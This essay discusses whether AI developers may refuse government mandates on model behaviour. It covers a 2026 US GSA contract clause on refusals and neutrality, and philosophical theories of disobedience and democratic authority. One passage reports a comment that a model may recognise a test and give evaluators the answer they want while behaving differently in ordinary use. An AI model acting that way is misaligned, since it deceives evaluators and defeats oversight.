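# Safety and values as grounds for refusing laws on AI

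## What a law can require of an AI developer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to text. The companies that build them shape which requests the models decline, which they answer with a warning, and how they handle moral and political questions. Governments have begun to take an interest in these decisions and sometimes overrule them. A company that objects may refuse to comply, usually on the grounds that compliance would help people do serious harm or that the values behind the rule are mistaken. Philosophers have long debated when anyone may disobey a law that a democracy has properly made, and it is not obvious that these two grounds justify disobedience equally well. The answer depends partly on the technology, particularly on what a government can change in a model by ordering a company to change it.

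### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A developer trains a language model by running a vast quantity of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. The developer shapes the model's opinions indirectly, through the text it selects and then through fine-tuning, a further round of training that rewards the kinds of answer the developer wants. Models learn mostly during fine-tuning to decline requests such as one for a nerve agent recipe. This is more a habit than a rule, because the same model may decline a request in one wording and answer it in another.

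Other controls sit outside the model's weights, where a company can change them quickly. It can put written instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation to tell the model what its job is and which subjects to avoid. It can give the model a store of documents to consult before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It can also run filters, which are separate programs that check each request and answer and may block either. Terms of use are a contract with the customer and do not block anything themselves. If a customer asks for something the terms forbid and the model supplies it, the company's remedy is to close the account.

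Several companies often share these controls. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's alert on a US procurement rule, lists four roles: a developer designs and trains the model, an operator hosts it, an integrator adapts it to a task with system prompts, documents and guardrails, and a service provider delivers the finished product to users. One firm may fill all four. If the roles are split, a government that wants different behaviour has to work out which firm to order to make the change, since an integrator can quickly rewrite a system prompt but usually cannot retrain the model.

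A law can regulate a developer's filters, its terms of use and its model's answers, though not with equal precision. An inspector can check whether a company obeyed an order to switch off a filter or strike a line from its terms of use. An order about how the model must answer is harder to obey and enforce. Retraining takes time and money, and no developer can promise how the retrained model will respond to every question. Lawmakers who care about the answers must therefore choose between requiring a particular step, a result, or only an honest effort towards a result. US officials went back and forth between the last two within seven months.

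### Removal mandates and value mandates

A mandate is a binding legal requirement on how an AI model must behave. Disputes over refusing to comply mostly concern two kinds of mandate. A removal mandate orders the developer to remove a restriction so that the model answers requests it would otherwise decline. For example, a legislature might forbid chatbots from withholding any information that a library may lawfully lend. A value mandate orders that the model express, favour or avoid certain moral or political positions. This includes a demand for neutrality, because somebody has to decide which positions the model must avoid as not neutral.

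People also use the word "refusal" for two different acts. A model refusal is a model declining a user's request, and a developer's refusal is a company declining a demand from a law or an official. A removal mandate targets model refusals, and a company that thinks those refusals prevent serious harm may refuse to comply.

In practice, one rule can both remove a restriction and change the values a model expresses. Suppose a developer has trained its model to decline requests for jokes about an ethnic group. Officials could order the company to remove the restriction, or they could call the restriction ideological and order the company to make the model neutral. Users might see the same result either way.

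### One clause that held both

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US federal government, released a draft clause for its contracts with AI vendors. Most of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covers administrative matters, such as who owns government data and how fast a vendor must report a security breach. Two passages cover what the model writes.

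Paragraph (d)(2) gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose. Under subparagraph (ii), the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on the vendor's "discretionary policies". This rule explicitly did not require retraining the model or altering its weights.

The passage covered only "discretionary" policies, meaning limits that vendors had chosen to add, and not refusals to supply something a statute already forbade. Paragraph (b) made the clause override any conflicting vendor policy, including terms of use. For government users, vendors would have had to disable filters and system prompts that enforced company policy. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to classify. On a plain reading, a model that declines because its developer trained it to follow company policy is refusing on the basis of that policy, yet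 the vendor did not have to retrain it. The trained-in refusals could probably have stayed, though a contracting officer might have disagreed, and GSA withdrew the passage before the question was settled. Oddly, paragraph (h)(2) of the same draft required vendors to report within seven days any change that reduced safety guardrails.

Paragraph (i)(1) required the vendor to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system was truthful, admitted uncertainty, and was a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It also barred the vendor from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in the system's output. The language goes back to an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency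 Requirements* (2025) explains that President Trump told agencies to buy only language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The only example of dogma in GSA's draft came from one side of American politics, which illustrates how a rule requiring neutrality can itself take a position.

The value requirement also extended to training. GSA had exempted the weights from the no-refusal passage, but it wanted the vendor to develop the system in line with the neutrality principles, and development includes training. The value requirement was also harder to change. Paragraph (j) let an agency and a vendor rewrite paragraph (d), which contained the ban on refusals, for a particular order, but not paragraph (i). A vendor that lost its contract for breaching the principles also had to pay reasonable costs of decommissioning the system, a liability the draft imposed for nothing else.

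After strong objections from industry, GSA published a second draft on 17 June 2026. Its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), presented the draft as a way to gather feedback before GSA decided how to proceed. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft dropped both the ban on refusals and the "any lawful purpose" licence, and that the government's licence now covered only the work defined in the contract and the features that the vendor sold commercially. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, also records the removal.

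The neutrality duty got stricter, requiring vendors to ensure compliance rather than make commercial efforts to ensure it. GSA dropped the mention of Diversity, Equity, Inclusion and referred to "ideological dogma" in general terms. It listed the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval sources, system prompts and other configuration as places where a vendor might introduce such dogma, which covers nearly every layer at which a company sets a model's behaviour. Vendors did gain some protection, and Crowell & Moring point to written notice and a chance to fix the fault before termination, as well as a cap on the costs.

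Pullin and colleagues also advise contractors to review how their systems handle politically and socially sensitive questions, and to record cases in which a commercial model declines a query that the government might want answered. So even with the removal passage gone, these lawyers thought the neutrality duty could apply to a vendor's content moderation.

According to Alston & Bird (2026), speakers at a public session on 14 July complained that the neutrality terms lacked objective benchmarks and that ill-defined neutrality raised free-expression concerns. The government could run its own tests on the model and keep the questions secret. One comment was that a model may recognise a test and give the answer the tester seems to want, but behave differently in ordinary use. If that is right, a vendor could pass the tests without complying with the terms, and officials would struggle to tell.

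GSA issued the final text on 28 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it replaces the neutrality framework with a single obligation to make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model so that it prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The prohibition on partisan or ideological judgments is gone, and none of the changes Mondaq lists restores the ban on refusals. The clause still overrides vendors' commercial terms, but a vendor's policy against certain uses no longer clearly conflicts with any rule.

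Some of the value requirement remains. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". It may also now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) adds that vendors must still hand over, on request, documentation and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists any principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording left officials a little room to pressure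 vendors, but less than before. That seems about right, because "objectivity" is vague enough for a determined official to use. However, a vendor that owes only reasonable efforts can defend itself much more easily than one that must guarantee neutrality.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports. It is a class deviation, a departure from the agency's own purchasing regulation that stands as policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal rule. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a later alert from Wiley, says formal rulemaking will follow.

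### A condition of sale and a statute

The GSA clause is a condition of sale, even though it uses the word "must". The executive order behind it bars agencies from buying certain models but doesn't forbid anyone to make them. A vendor that finds the terms intolerable can decline to bid, lose the revenue, and keep selling the same model to everyone else. A company within the scope of a statute, such as New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, has no such option. Crowell & Moring report that on 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to lead enforcement of the act. If a vendor fails to satisfy GSA, a contracting officer may stop using its product, whereas a developer that breaks the RAISE Act faces the attorney general even if it never wanted to sell to the state.

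The line is less clear in commerce than in law. Under the March draft, a contractor answered for the conduct of any company whose AI it used. Pullin and colleagues observe that even under the June version, contractors still had to ensure that outside AI providers complied, including providers that might have no contract with the government and might not know they were supporting a federal one. A company can switch off a filter for one customer, but if a government buyer's terms govern the training data, the company must either pay to train a separate version or sell everyone the version that the government prefers. A large enough customer can therefore shape what the public gets without passing any law. Both legal and commercial pressure led to disputes in 2026, when the AI company xAI challenged a Colorado statute and its competitor Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over contract terms.

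The difference also affects why a company should comply. A vendor that signs the GSA clause has a duty to comply because it agreed to, but a developer covered by a statute made no such agreement, so any duty it has must come from the law's authority. Authority here means the power to create duties to obey, as distinct from the power to enforce, which a gunman also has. An institution is legitimate if its claim to authority is justified. A legitimate law gives people a content-independent reason to obey, meaning one that holds because lawmakers validly made the law, whatever the law says. Philosophers disagree about where a democracy gets this authority and what its limits are.

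A developer can refuse a law by suing to have it struck down, declining a contract, withdrawing its product from the market, or staying and openly not complying. Suing uses a procedure that the legal system provides, and a company that declines a sale or leaves a market ordinarily breaks no law. Only open non-compliance sets the company's own judgment directly against a law that claims to bind it.

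## Two grounds for refusing, and how to tell them apart

A developer that openly breaks a law has to explain why, and one press release can easily object both that the law is harmful and that its values are bad. Writing out each objection as a separate argument helps show what the company would have to prove.

### The two arguments

The argument for a safety-based refusal runs as follows:

1. The law requires the developer to make its model do a certain thing.
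2. If the model does it, some people will suffer serious harm that they would otherwise have escaped.
3. A developer may disobey a valid law if obeying would help to cause harm that is serious and likely enough.
4. So the developer may disobey this law.

Premise 2 is a causal claim. It requires that the model can give real help, that somebody is likely to use that help to hurt people, and that this person could not get much the same help elsewhere. Evidence can bear on each condition, and lawmakers have no principled reason to deny any of them. They usually accept some version of premise 3 as well, since criminal law commonly punishes people who knowingly supply the means for a murder. It is harder to say how serious and how likely the harm must be.

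The argument for a value-based refusal has the same shape:

1. The law requires the developer to build a model that expresses certain values or acts on them.
2. Those values are mistaken.
3. A developer may disobey a valid law if obeying would mean building mistaken values into its product.
4. So the developer may disobey this law.

Here premise 2 is a moral claim, and the lawmakers rejected it when they passed the law. Premise 3 also seems too broad. Everyone who loses a vote on a moral question thinks the majority's values are mistaken, so if premise 3 held without limit, laws on moral questions would bind only the people who already agreed with them. The developer has to add a condition, perhaps that the mistake is extreme, or that the law makes the company express values it rejects rather than merely tolerate them. A safety-based refusal has less of this problem because most laws don't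 help anyone do serious harm.

The distinction isn't always clear. Suppose a legislature accepts a forecast that a mandate carries a small chance of causing a deadly epidemic, but passes it anyway because it expects faster vaccine research. A developer might accept the same forecast and still think the risk is wrong to take. The two sides then agree about the size of the risk but disagree about whether the benefit justifies it, which is a moral question even if the whole debate is about epidemics.

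### Two tests

Two tests help to sort such cases. The shared-values test is whether the developer would still refuse if it kept its factual beliefs but shared the law's values, including how much weight it gives each one. The no-harm test is whether it would still refuse if it kept its own values but compliance somehow hurt no one. A developer with a safety-based objection would still refuse in the first case but not in the second, and one with a value-based objection would do the opposite. The developer in the vaccine example would comply if it weighed risks as the legislature does, so its objection is at least partly value-based.

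The no-harm test needs a rule about what counts as harm. *The Overweighted Integrity Problem* (Fritz, 2025), a philosophical paper on conscience laws in health care, quotes Karen Brauer, the president of Pharmacists for Life, who refused even to refer patients to another provider. She compared a referral to telling someone about a man down the street who kills people. On her view a referral for an abortion leads to a death, so she could present her refusal as safety-based. But that argument only works for people who share her view of abortion, and the lawmakers do not. For the no-harm test, harm should therefore mean what the lawmakers themselves would recognise as harm, such as illness, injury or the death of a patient. On that reading, Brauer's ground is value-based, because she would still refuse if nobody were harmed and would stop refusing if she shared the law's values.

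The tests also show that the kind of mandate doesn't settle the ground. Here are four invented laws, each with a developer that objects to it:

| | The developer objects to the harm | The developer objects to the values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal mandate | Models must answer requests on making pathogens more dangerous | Models must stop declining requests for lawful sexual content |
| Value mandate | Models must affirm the worth of traditional medicine by telling diabetic patients that a herbal tonic can replace insulin | Models must present the state's position on abortion as correct |

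The pathogen law might come from lawmakers who care about open science. A developer that cared about it just as much would still refuse if it believed the answers would help someone start an epidemic, but it would comply if they were useless to anyone with bad intentions. With the abortion law, by contrast, a company that agreed with the state would probably comply, and one that disagreed would still object even if the model's answers never hurt anybody.

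The insulin law is a value mandate because its purpose is to honour a tradition, and it requires the medical claim as part of doing so. Even a developer who greatly respects traditional medicine would refuse, since patients who stop taking insulin can die. The no-harm test gives a less clear result here, because some developers would refuse to have a model repeat a disproved claim even to people it couldn't hurt. These developers also object to the dishonesty, whether or not it causes harm.

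The law on sexual content removes a restriction, just as the pathogen law does, but the developer in the table objects only because it finds the material degrading. If it came to think that adults should read whatever they like, it would comply. Another company might refuse on safety grounds to follow the same law, because it expects children to get hold of the material. The ground for a refusal therefore depends on why the company objects, and one law can draw both kinds of refusal. GSA's proposed ban on refusals would have covered company filters against both pathogen questions and erotica.

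### Refusing on the ground of rights

Suppose a company agrees with the state about abortion but still refuses to make its model call the state's position correct, because it thinks no government should dictate a speaker's moral views. It would refuse even if it shared the law's values and nobody were harmed. This is a rights-based refusal. Its argument has a different middle step, which is that complying would violate someone's basic rights and no law can oblige anyone to do that. The developer has to name the right and the person who holds it. Which rights limit a democracy's authority is a separate and large question.

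The right at stake may belong to the company or to someone else. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a person may sometimes disobey a law that wrongly invades their own rights against the government. A passage quoted in the Oxford Philosophical Society's *Members' Day* describes this as a feature of having rights against a government, not a separate right of conscience. *Democratic Disobedience* (Markovits 2005) describes a wider version within the liberal tradition, on which people who side with the victims may also disobey. On that view, a developer could refuse on behalf of its users. If a law required chatbots to report every user who mentioned attending a banned church, a company might think the church's teachings false, expect the police to ignore the reports, and still refuse because the law violated its users' rights.

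Rights-based refusals overlap with those based on safety and values. A law that helped murderers would threaten the right to life, so a developer could object on grounds of both safety and rights. A law that exposed millions of strangers to a slight risk of an epidemic would still raise a safety objection, but it is unclear whether it would violate anyone's rights. A law that made models describe an ethnic minority as unfit to vote would express bad values and also deny the minority equal standing. The no-harm test relies on lawmakers' idea of harm, so if they discount that minority's suffering, the test might classify the refusal as value-based. An objection based on rights avoids this problem, because the minority has its rights whether or not the majority admits it.

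According to Markovits, much of the older theory of disobedience takes the liberal view that only a violation of rights can justify disobedience, and that mere harm to someone's interests cannot. Dworkin therefore doubted that people were justified in breaking the law to protest policies they thought merely foolish. He had in mind the stationing of American nuclear missiles in Europe in the 1980s, which Markovits thinks may have been reckless but was probably within a democratic government's authority.

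That is a problem for safety-based refusals, since "this policy is reckless" is close to what a developer says about the pathogen law. But one important difference is that the missile protesters broke other laws, typically by trespassing, to object to something the government was doing, whereas under a removal mandate the government orders the developer itself to do the dangerous thing.

### Protest and refusal

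The standard definitions of the two acts, civil disobedience and conscientious refusal, come from the American philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually intended to change a law or policy. The protesters appeal to principles of justice that the majority already accepts, and they accept the legal consequences. Conscientious refusal is non-compliance with a more or less direct order. The person who refuses need not be trying to persuade anyone and may act on religious or other principles that the community doesn't share. Rawls's examples include early Christians who would not perform pagan rites, pacifists who would not serve in an army, and Henry David Thoreau, who would not pay a tax that he thought made him an agent of injustice to others.

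A developer that disobeys a mandate is usually refusing in this sense, because the government has ordered it to act and can often see whether it has. But companies also publish statements, brief journalists and hope for repeal, which is closer to civil disobedience. Rawls himself said that real cases show no sharp line between the two, and Nehushtan (2017) argues in *Civic Conscience, Selective Conscientious Objection and Lack of Choice* that the distinction is often misguided. Which of the two is more defensible is also disputed. According to the publisher's note on the Diversity Reading List, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues in *Conscience and Conviction* that civil disobedience is more defensible than private objection because people engaged in it openly try to communicate.

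Rawls's most useful contrast here is between principles that the community shares and principles that it doesn't. Neither of his categories matches the safety-based or the value-based ground. The pathogen refusal appeals to a shared principle, that nobody should help to kill people on a large scale. The abortion refusal probably can't, since the community is divided over abortion. Rawls gives considerable weight to refusals that appeal to shared principles. He says a soldier may refuse an order to commit plainly unlawful acts of war, because his duty not to become the agent of grave injustice outweighs his duty to obey. The soldier doesn't have to comply while he appeals to a higher authority. But Rawls says the law cannot always give way to private conviction, and his extreme example is a religion that practises human sacrifice.

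But Rawls also wanted people to reserve civil disobedience for clear injustices, mainly serious violations of equal liberty, and not to use it against ordinary economic policies. Judging those policies takes statistics, theory and hunch, and it is hard to rule out self-interest or convince others of one's good faith. Forecasts of what people will do with an AI model raise much the same problems, and the company making them also has a business to protect. Rawls applied this restriction to protest, which aims to persuade a majority, but he still required the soldier to reasonably believe that the violation was plain. A developer with a vague worry about misuse doesn't meet that standard.

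### Helping others to do wrong

Rawls's soldier would commit the wrong himself, but if a developer's model explains how to alter a virus, a user would carry out any attack. The developer's objection is therefore one of complicity, meaning involvement in a wrong that someone else commits. In *Conscience Wars and Complicity Claims*, NeJaime and Siegel (2015) use the term for the claims of religious objectors who seek exemptions from laws that they say would make them complicit in conduct they consider sinful. Their example is *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), in which a company didn't want its employees' health insurance to cover certain contraceptives. The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall recounts that the US Supreme Court held that the requirement to cover them burdened the religious freedom of the family that owned the company and, by extension, of the company.

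In *Conscience and Complicity*, Sepinwall objects that this idea of complicity is far broader than anything in legal doctrine or moral theory. The traditional objector refuses to fight in a war, whereas these employers refused to subsidise insurance that employees might use to do something the employers thought wrong. By this comparison, a safety-based refusal looks like the weaker claim, because a company that won't let its own product endorse a moral view is closer to the traditional objector than a company that worries about its users.

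But the nature of the act matters as well as distance. Employees who use contraception do something lawful that they see nothing wrong with, whereas a person who deliberately spreads a disease commits a crime under the laws of the same state that passed the mandate. The pathogen developer objects that the state's order will help people do what the state itself forbids, so it isn't asking anyone to defer to its private idea of sin. If the facts are right, that answers much of Sepinwall's complaint.

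Refusals of either kind burden other people. Fritz describes Tamesha Means, whose amniotic sac ruptured when she was eighteen weeks pregnant. Staff at the only hospital in her Michigan county, which was Catholic, sent her home with two Tylenol and didn't tell her that her fetus would not survive or that an abortion could reduce the risk of serious complications. The law required the hospital to disclose only "morally legitimate alternatives". The staff avoided what the hospital saw as wrongdoing, but the patient lacked facts she needed. A model that declines medical or biological questions can leave an honest user in a similar position. NeJaime and Siegel want anyone debating exemptions to consider these third parties. Laycock, in *Religious Liberty for Politically Active Minority Groups*, replies that their argument would in effect take away religious conservatives' right to object on these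 issues. He may be right about religious exemptions, but the interests of third parties still count when a company decides what millions of people can ask.

### Integrity

An objector can also argue, without appealing to other people's conduct, that compliance would betray its own deepest commitments. Fritz treats this kind of integrity as the strongest reason to accommodate conscience. He takes it to be subjective, since a nurse who wrongly believes that a procedure is murder still feels that she has betrayed herself by assisting. A developer making a value-based refusal could use this to rewrite its second premise, so that it would only have to show that it sincerely believes the law's values are mistaken, not that they are.

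That is much easier to prove, but it supports much less. Fritz treats integrity as one reason among others, which the burdens a refusal puts on patients and colleagues can outweigh. He argues that laws protecting staff from any association with care they oppose give it too much weight. It is also unclear whether a company has integrity in the relevant sense. Fritz notes that some writers think institutions can lose their integrity when forced to act against their mission, and an AI company that has published principles for its model has a mission of a sort. But the nurse's case is moving largely because she loses her self-respect. A corporation doesn't feel that loss, though its employees may, and they can resign.

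Safety arguments depend on what competitors do, while integrity arguments don't. Suppose every rival obeys the pathogen law and gives equally good answers. One company's refusal then prevents little or nothing, because a user with bad intentions can go elsewhere, so the safety argument loses its premise that refusing prevents harm. The integrity argument still holds, because it concerns only the company's own conduct. A company refusing on integrity grounds might happily accept an exemption that left the law in place for everyone else, whereas a company afraid of an epidemic would want the law repealed.

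Some objectors have an alternative to disobedience. *Responsive Government and Duties of Conscience* (Hughes 2014) considers people who sensibly, even if mistakenly, regard part of a useful system of laws as unjust. They have some duty to support the system and some duty not to take part willingly in injustice, and Hughes argues that only a genuine attempt to change the law satisfies both. This requires a government that listens, and AI companies have had more success in getting a hearing than most citizens. GSA, for example, dropped its ban on refusals after industry objected. A developer that dislikes a mandated value could comply and campaign against the rule. This advice is much worse for the pathogen law, because people could die before the campaign succeeds.

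### The reason that moved the company and the reason that justifies it

Companies seldom act for a single reason. A firm that declines to produce erotica may find it distasteful but also fear for its brand and worry about children. Mixed motives don't by themselves discredit a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* points out that King, Gandhi and Parks belonged to the groups whose rights they championed and had much to gain. Rawls ruled out disobedience based solely on self-interest, but he also admitted that people can't always be sure of their own conscientiousness.

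Whether a refusal is justified can be completely independent of the motive for it. One company might refuse the pathogen law because its founders despise the governing party, although the law really would help someone to start an epidemic. Another might refuse out of sincere fear, although the information is useless to attackers. The first seems to have a justification it doesn't care about, and the second seems to act in good faith without one. The people who would have died in the epidemic have the same claim to protection whatever the founders think of the government.

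Some theories do treat the refuser's conviction as the ground for refusing. If integrity justifies a refusal, a company that doesn't hold the conviction has nothing to protect. Fritz contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe, who argues that conscience deserves respect because, when people reason impartially, it comes as close to moral truth as humans can get. Fritz replies that nobody can say with confidence what an impartial judge would conclude about disputes such as early abortion. Dworkin considered conviction for a different reason. According to *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply to his paper of the same title, he wanted to judge disobedience by the kind of conviction behind it, so that people who disagreed about the missiles could still agree about the protest. The reply welcomes this aim but rejects his conclusion that such protests are very hard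 to justify.

Dworkin's aim is attractive for AI as well, because people who disagree about a mandate could still agree on which type of objection deserves consideration. But an objection of the right type can still fail to justify a refusal, as when a safety-based refusal rests on a false forecast. To decide whether a developer may disobey, someone has to identify the ground that would justify the refusal if its premises were true, and then check those premises.

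Motive still matters as evidence. Outsiders often can't check a company's forecast of harm, and they have less reason to trust it if the company would have refused anyway. Both tests are hypothetical, so nobody can observe their results, but a company's conduct gives clues. A developer that fears an epidemic should be willing to answer pathogen questions for vetted laboratories under supervision, since that removes most of the danger. If it refuses that too, or sells the same capability to a customer it likes better, the public has good reason to doubt that safety was its main concern.

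## Why a democratic law binds people who disagree with it

Suppose the companies are acting in good faith. One developer sincerely believes the state is wrong about abortion, and another has good evidence that answering pathogen questions would get people killed. An elected legislature passed both laws by the proper procedure. Philosophers disagree about whether that fact gives either company a moral reason to comply, and about how strong that reason is.

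### What a duty to obey would be

A political obligation is a moral duty to obey the law because it is the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* distinguishes it from a legal obligation, which is only a fact about what the law requires. People living under a tyrant have legal obligations but may have no moral duty to fulfil them. A political obligation would often make little practical difference, because people already have good reason to do much of what the law requires, such as not murdering. It matters when a law requires something that people would otherwise have no reason to do, or would have reason to avoid.

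Daniel Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues that a law with authority gives people a reason to obey it whatever its content, and that this reason replaces their own judgement of the law's merits. If the law requires gun owners to have a licence, they must set aside their own view of whether licensing is worthwhile, rather than weigh the law against it. Viehoff, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, calls this kind of reason pre-emptive. Others think the law is just one weighty reason among many.

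On either view the duty is pro tanto, meaning it always counts for something but a stronger reason can outweigh it. Raz also allows that a law may set aside only some of the reasons for disobeying it. A developer that accepts the duty can therefore still refuse to comply if the law did not set aside its reason for refusing, or if that reason is stronger than the duty.

### From disagreement to a duty

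Rawls holds that everyone has a natural duty, which people have simply as moral agents and without having promised anything, to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. In *A Theory of Justice*, he argues that under a reasonably just constitution this duty covers some unjust laws too. He reasons that no way of making laws guarantees just ones, so people who ought to support a majority-rule constitution must put up with some laws they think unjust. But the burdens of injustice should fall fairly evenly on different groups over time, and nobody has to accept the loss of basic liberties. The duty is therefore firm for ordinary injustice but doubtful for a minority that has suffered injustice for years.

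Rawls's argument explains why people should tolerate some bad laws, but citizens also disagree about which laws are bad. Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) starts from that disagreement. People need a common policy on taxes or abortion even though they disagree about justice. If each of them obeyed only the laws they thought just, they would have many policies instead of one. Waldron argues that people designing a decision procedure have no reasonable basis for giving one side's view more weight than the other's, and majority voting weighs them equally. Somebody who thinks the law unjust can still recognise that the procedure gave their vote the same weight as anyone else's. It is less clear that this creates a duty to obey, and Viehoff lists Waldron as only "perhaps" holding that democracies have an authority that other governments lack.

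Thomas Christiano fills this gap by arguing that disobedience wrongs the people who voted. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, summarises the theory of his book, and Viehoff sets out how it leads to obedience. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally.
2. People disagree about what that involves, and they easily misjudge other people's interests and favour their own.
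3. An honest attempt to treat someone equally can therefore look to that person like contempt.
4. People have a fundamental interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals. This is the principle of public equality.
5. When people disagree about their common rules, they can treat each other as equals in a way that everyone can see by giving each person an equal say.
6. Someone who disobeys the result puts their own judgement above everyone else's and so publicly treats the others as inferiors.
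7. Citizens therefore have a duty to obey democratic laws, including those they think mistaken.

Ivan Mladenović (2015), in *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice*, recounts an example that Christiano uses to explain why visibility matters. A debtor pays money into his creditor's bank account on the agreed day without telling him. The creditor receives many payments that day and doesn't notice this one. He has his money, but he can't see that the debtor has treated him fairly, as he could if the debtor had paid him in person.

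According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, the duty that Christiano derives normally takes priority over the ideas of equality that people argue about when they make laws. A citizen therefore can't escape it by producing a better theory of justice. But Christiano thinks a democracy loses its authority when it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights.

A coin toss would also give nobody more say than anyone else, so equality alone doesn't explain why people should vote. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) argues that a democracy has authority because its procedure makes better decisions than chance and is the best of those that all reasonable citizens could accept. Government by experts might make even better decisions, but reasonable people would dispute who the experts were. Estlund expects democracies to do fairly well at avoiding "primary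 bads", which are war, famine, economic or political collapse, epidemic and genocide.

Estlund then has to explain why the law binds people who never agreed to obey it. Consent to become a slave creates no obligation, because it is wrong to give that consent. Estlund argues that, by symmetry, refusing consent has no effect when it is wrong to refuse. If a state does morally necessary work, people ought to accept its authority, and they have the same duty to obey as if they had accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gopal Sreenivasan's worry that the duty might follow directly from whatever made the refusal wrong, in which case consent adds nothing. The developer would have a duty to obey whether or not Sreenivasan is right. On Estlund's view, that duty also covers laws that turn out badly, because it depends on how well the procedure generally performs.

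### Why "the values are wrong" is a weak ground

The developer objects to the law requiring models to present the state's position on abortion as correct because it thinks the position is mistaken. The law's opponents in the legislature presumably made the same objection and lost. On Waldron's account, people need a law on this question because they can't agree about it, so a company that treats its own answer as a reason to disobey reopens a question that the vote settled. If thinking a value mandate wrong were a good enough excuse for disobeying it, such mandates would bind only the companies that already agreed with them and would hardly change any model's answers.

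Under both Rawls's and Estlund's theories, a law that takes the wrong position on a contested moral question can still bind people who disagree with it. Rawls expects citizens to bear such a mistake unless it takes away someone's basic liberties. For Estlund, one bad law doesn't cancel the authority of a procedure that generally does better than chance. The developer could claim that legislatures do no better than chance on moral questions, but it would then have to deny the authority of moral laws it approves of, such as those against discrimination.

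A careful developer can answer Christiano by saying that it refuses because the state's position is wrong, not because the company thinks so. Viehoff defends this distinction. He argues that if I believe justice requires something, my reason for doing it is that justice requires it, and my belief is not a further reason. People who disobey an unjust law therefore needn't claim special status for their own opinions. They can offer everyone the same rule, which is to obey democratic decisions unless they are unjust.

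The logic seems right, but the rule doesn't help people who disagree about which decisions are unjust, because each of them will apply it differently. The public sees a company overruling the legislature. Even if the company is right, the public doesn't see that it is, like a creditor who never noticed a debtor's payment.

Viehoff also objects to Christiano that respecting people's capacity for judgement means protecting their free speech, and perhaps giving them a vote, but doesn't normally require treating their votes as binding. He also denies that obedience makes people more autonomous, because when a majority decision binds me, I gain a tiny share of control over millions of other people and lose a large share of control over myself.

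But Viehoff still defends a duty to obey, and an AI company would find his version harder to escape. He compares citizens to spouses. If one spouse earns much more and could leave without hardship, a marriage of equals requires her not to use that advantage to win arguments, even when she is right. Citizens also need common rules, and by obeying the results of an equal vote they avoid rules that depend on who has more money or influence. A taxpayer who withholds payment over a moral disagreement hardly changes the budget, but a developer that refuses a value mandate uses its control of the product to impose its own values on what may be millions of users.

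However, value mandates differ from taxes in a way that might help the developer's case. The philosopher Matthew Noah Smith, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, thinks that a duty to obey would require decent people to remake themselves to fit values that are not their own. That seems wrong for a speed limit, but it sounds closer to the truth for an order to build something that affirms a creed. Still, the company has to remake only its model, and its staff can keep their beliefs. Viehoff points out that democracy leaves the losing side free to campaign, which would make little sense if obeying meant agreeing that the majority was right. The company can comply and still argue publicly that the state is wrong.

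If the law also forbids the essay, the company has a much better objection, because Christiano leaves disagreements about how to live to rights such as freedom of conscience and expression, which a vote can't simply override. The company would then be basing its refusal on rights rather than values.

### Whether a vote settles a question of danger

Legislators can't make a virus harmless by voting, but that doesn't make their vote matter less in the pathogen developer's case. They can't make abortion right or wrong by voting either, and in both cases they settle what people are to do. Christiano's argument relies on people's fallibility about facts as well as about morality. Suppose legislators heard the developer's forecast, were convinced by a more reassuring one, and passed the law. If the developer disobeys because it trusts its own biologists, it puts its judgement above the legislators',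 just as the other company did.

Refusing a law over safety can differ from refusing it over values, though. Suppose a town votes to reopen a bridge and an engineer then finds a cracked beam. If she keeps the bridge shut, she overrules the voters' belief that it is safe, but she shares their aim of keeping people safe, and they would probably thank her if they saw the beam. In the abortion refusal, the majority may know everything the company knows and still disagree. This difference holds only when the voters are mistaken about the facts. If they knew about the crack and accepted the risk, the engineer's objection would be partly about values, like the developer's in the vaccine example, and they would have voted on that trade-off.

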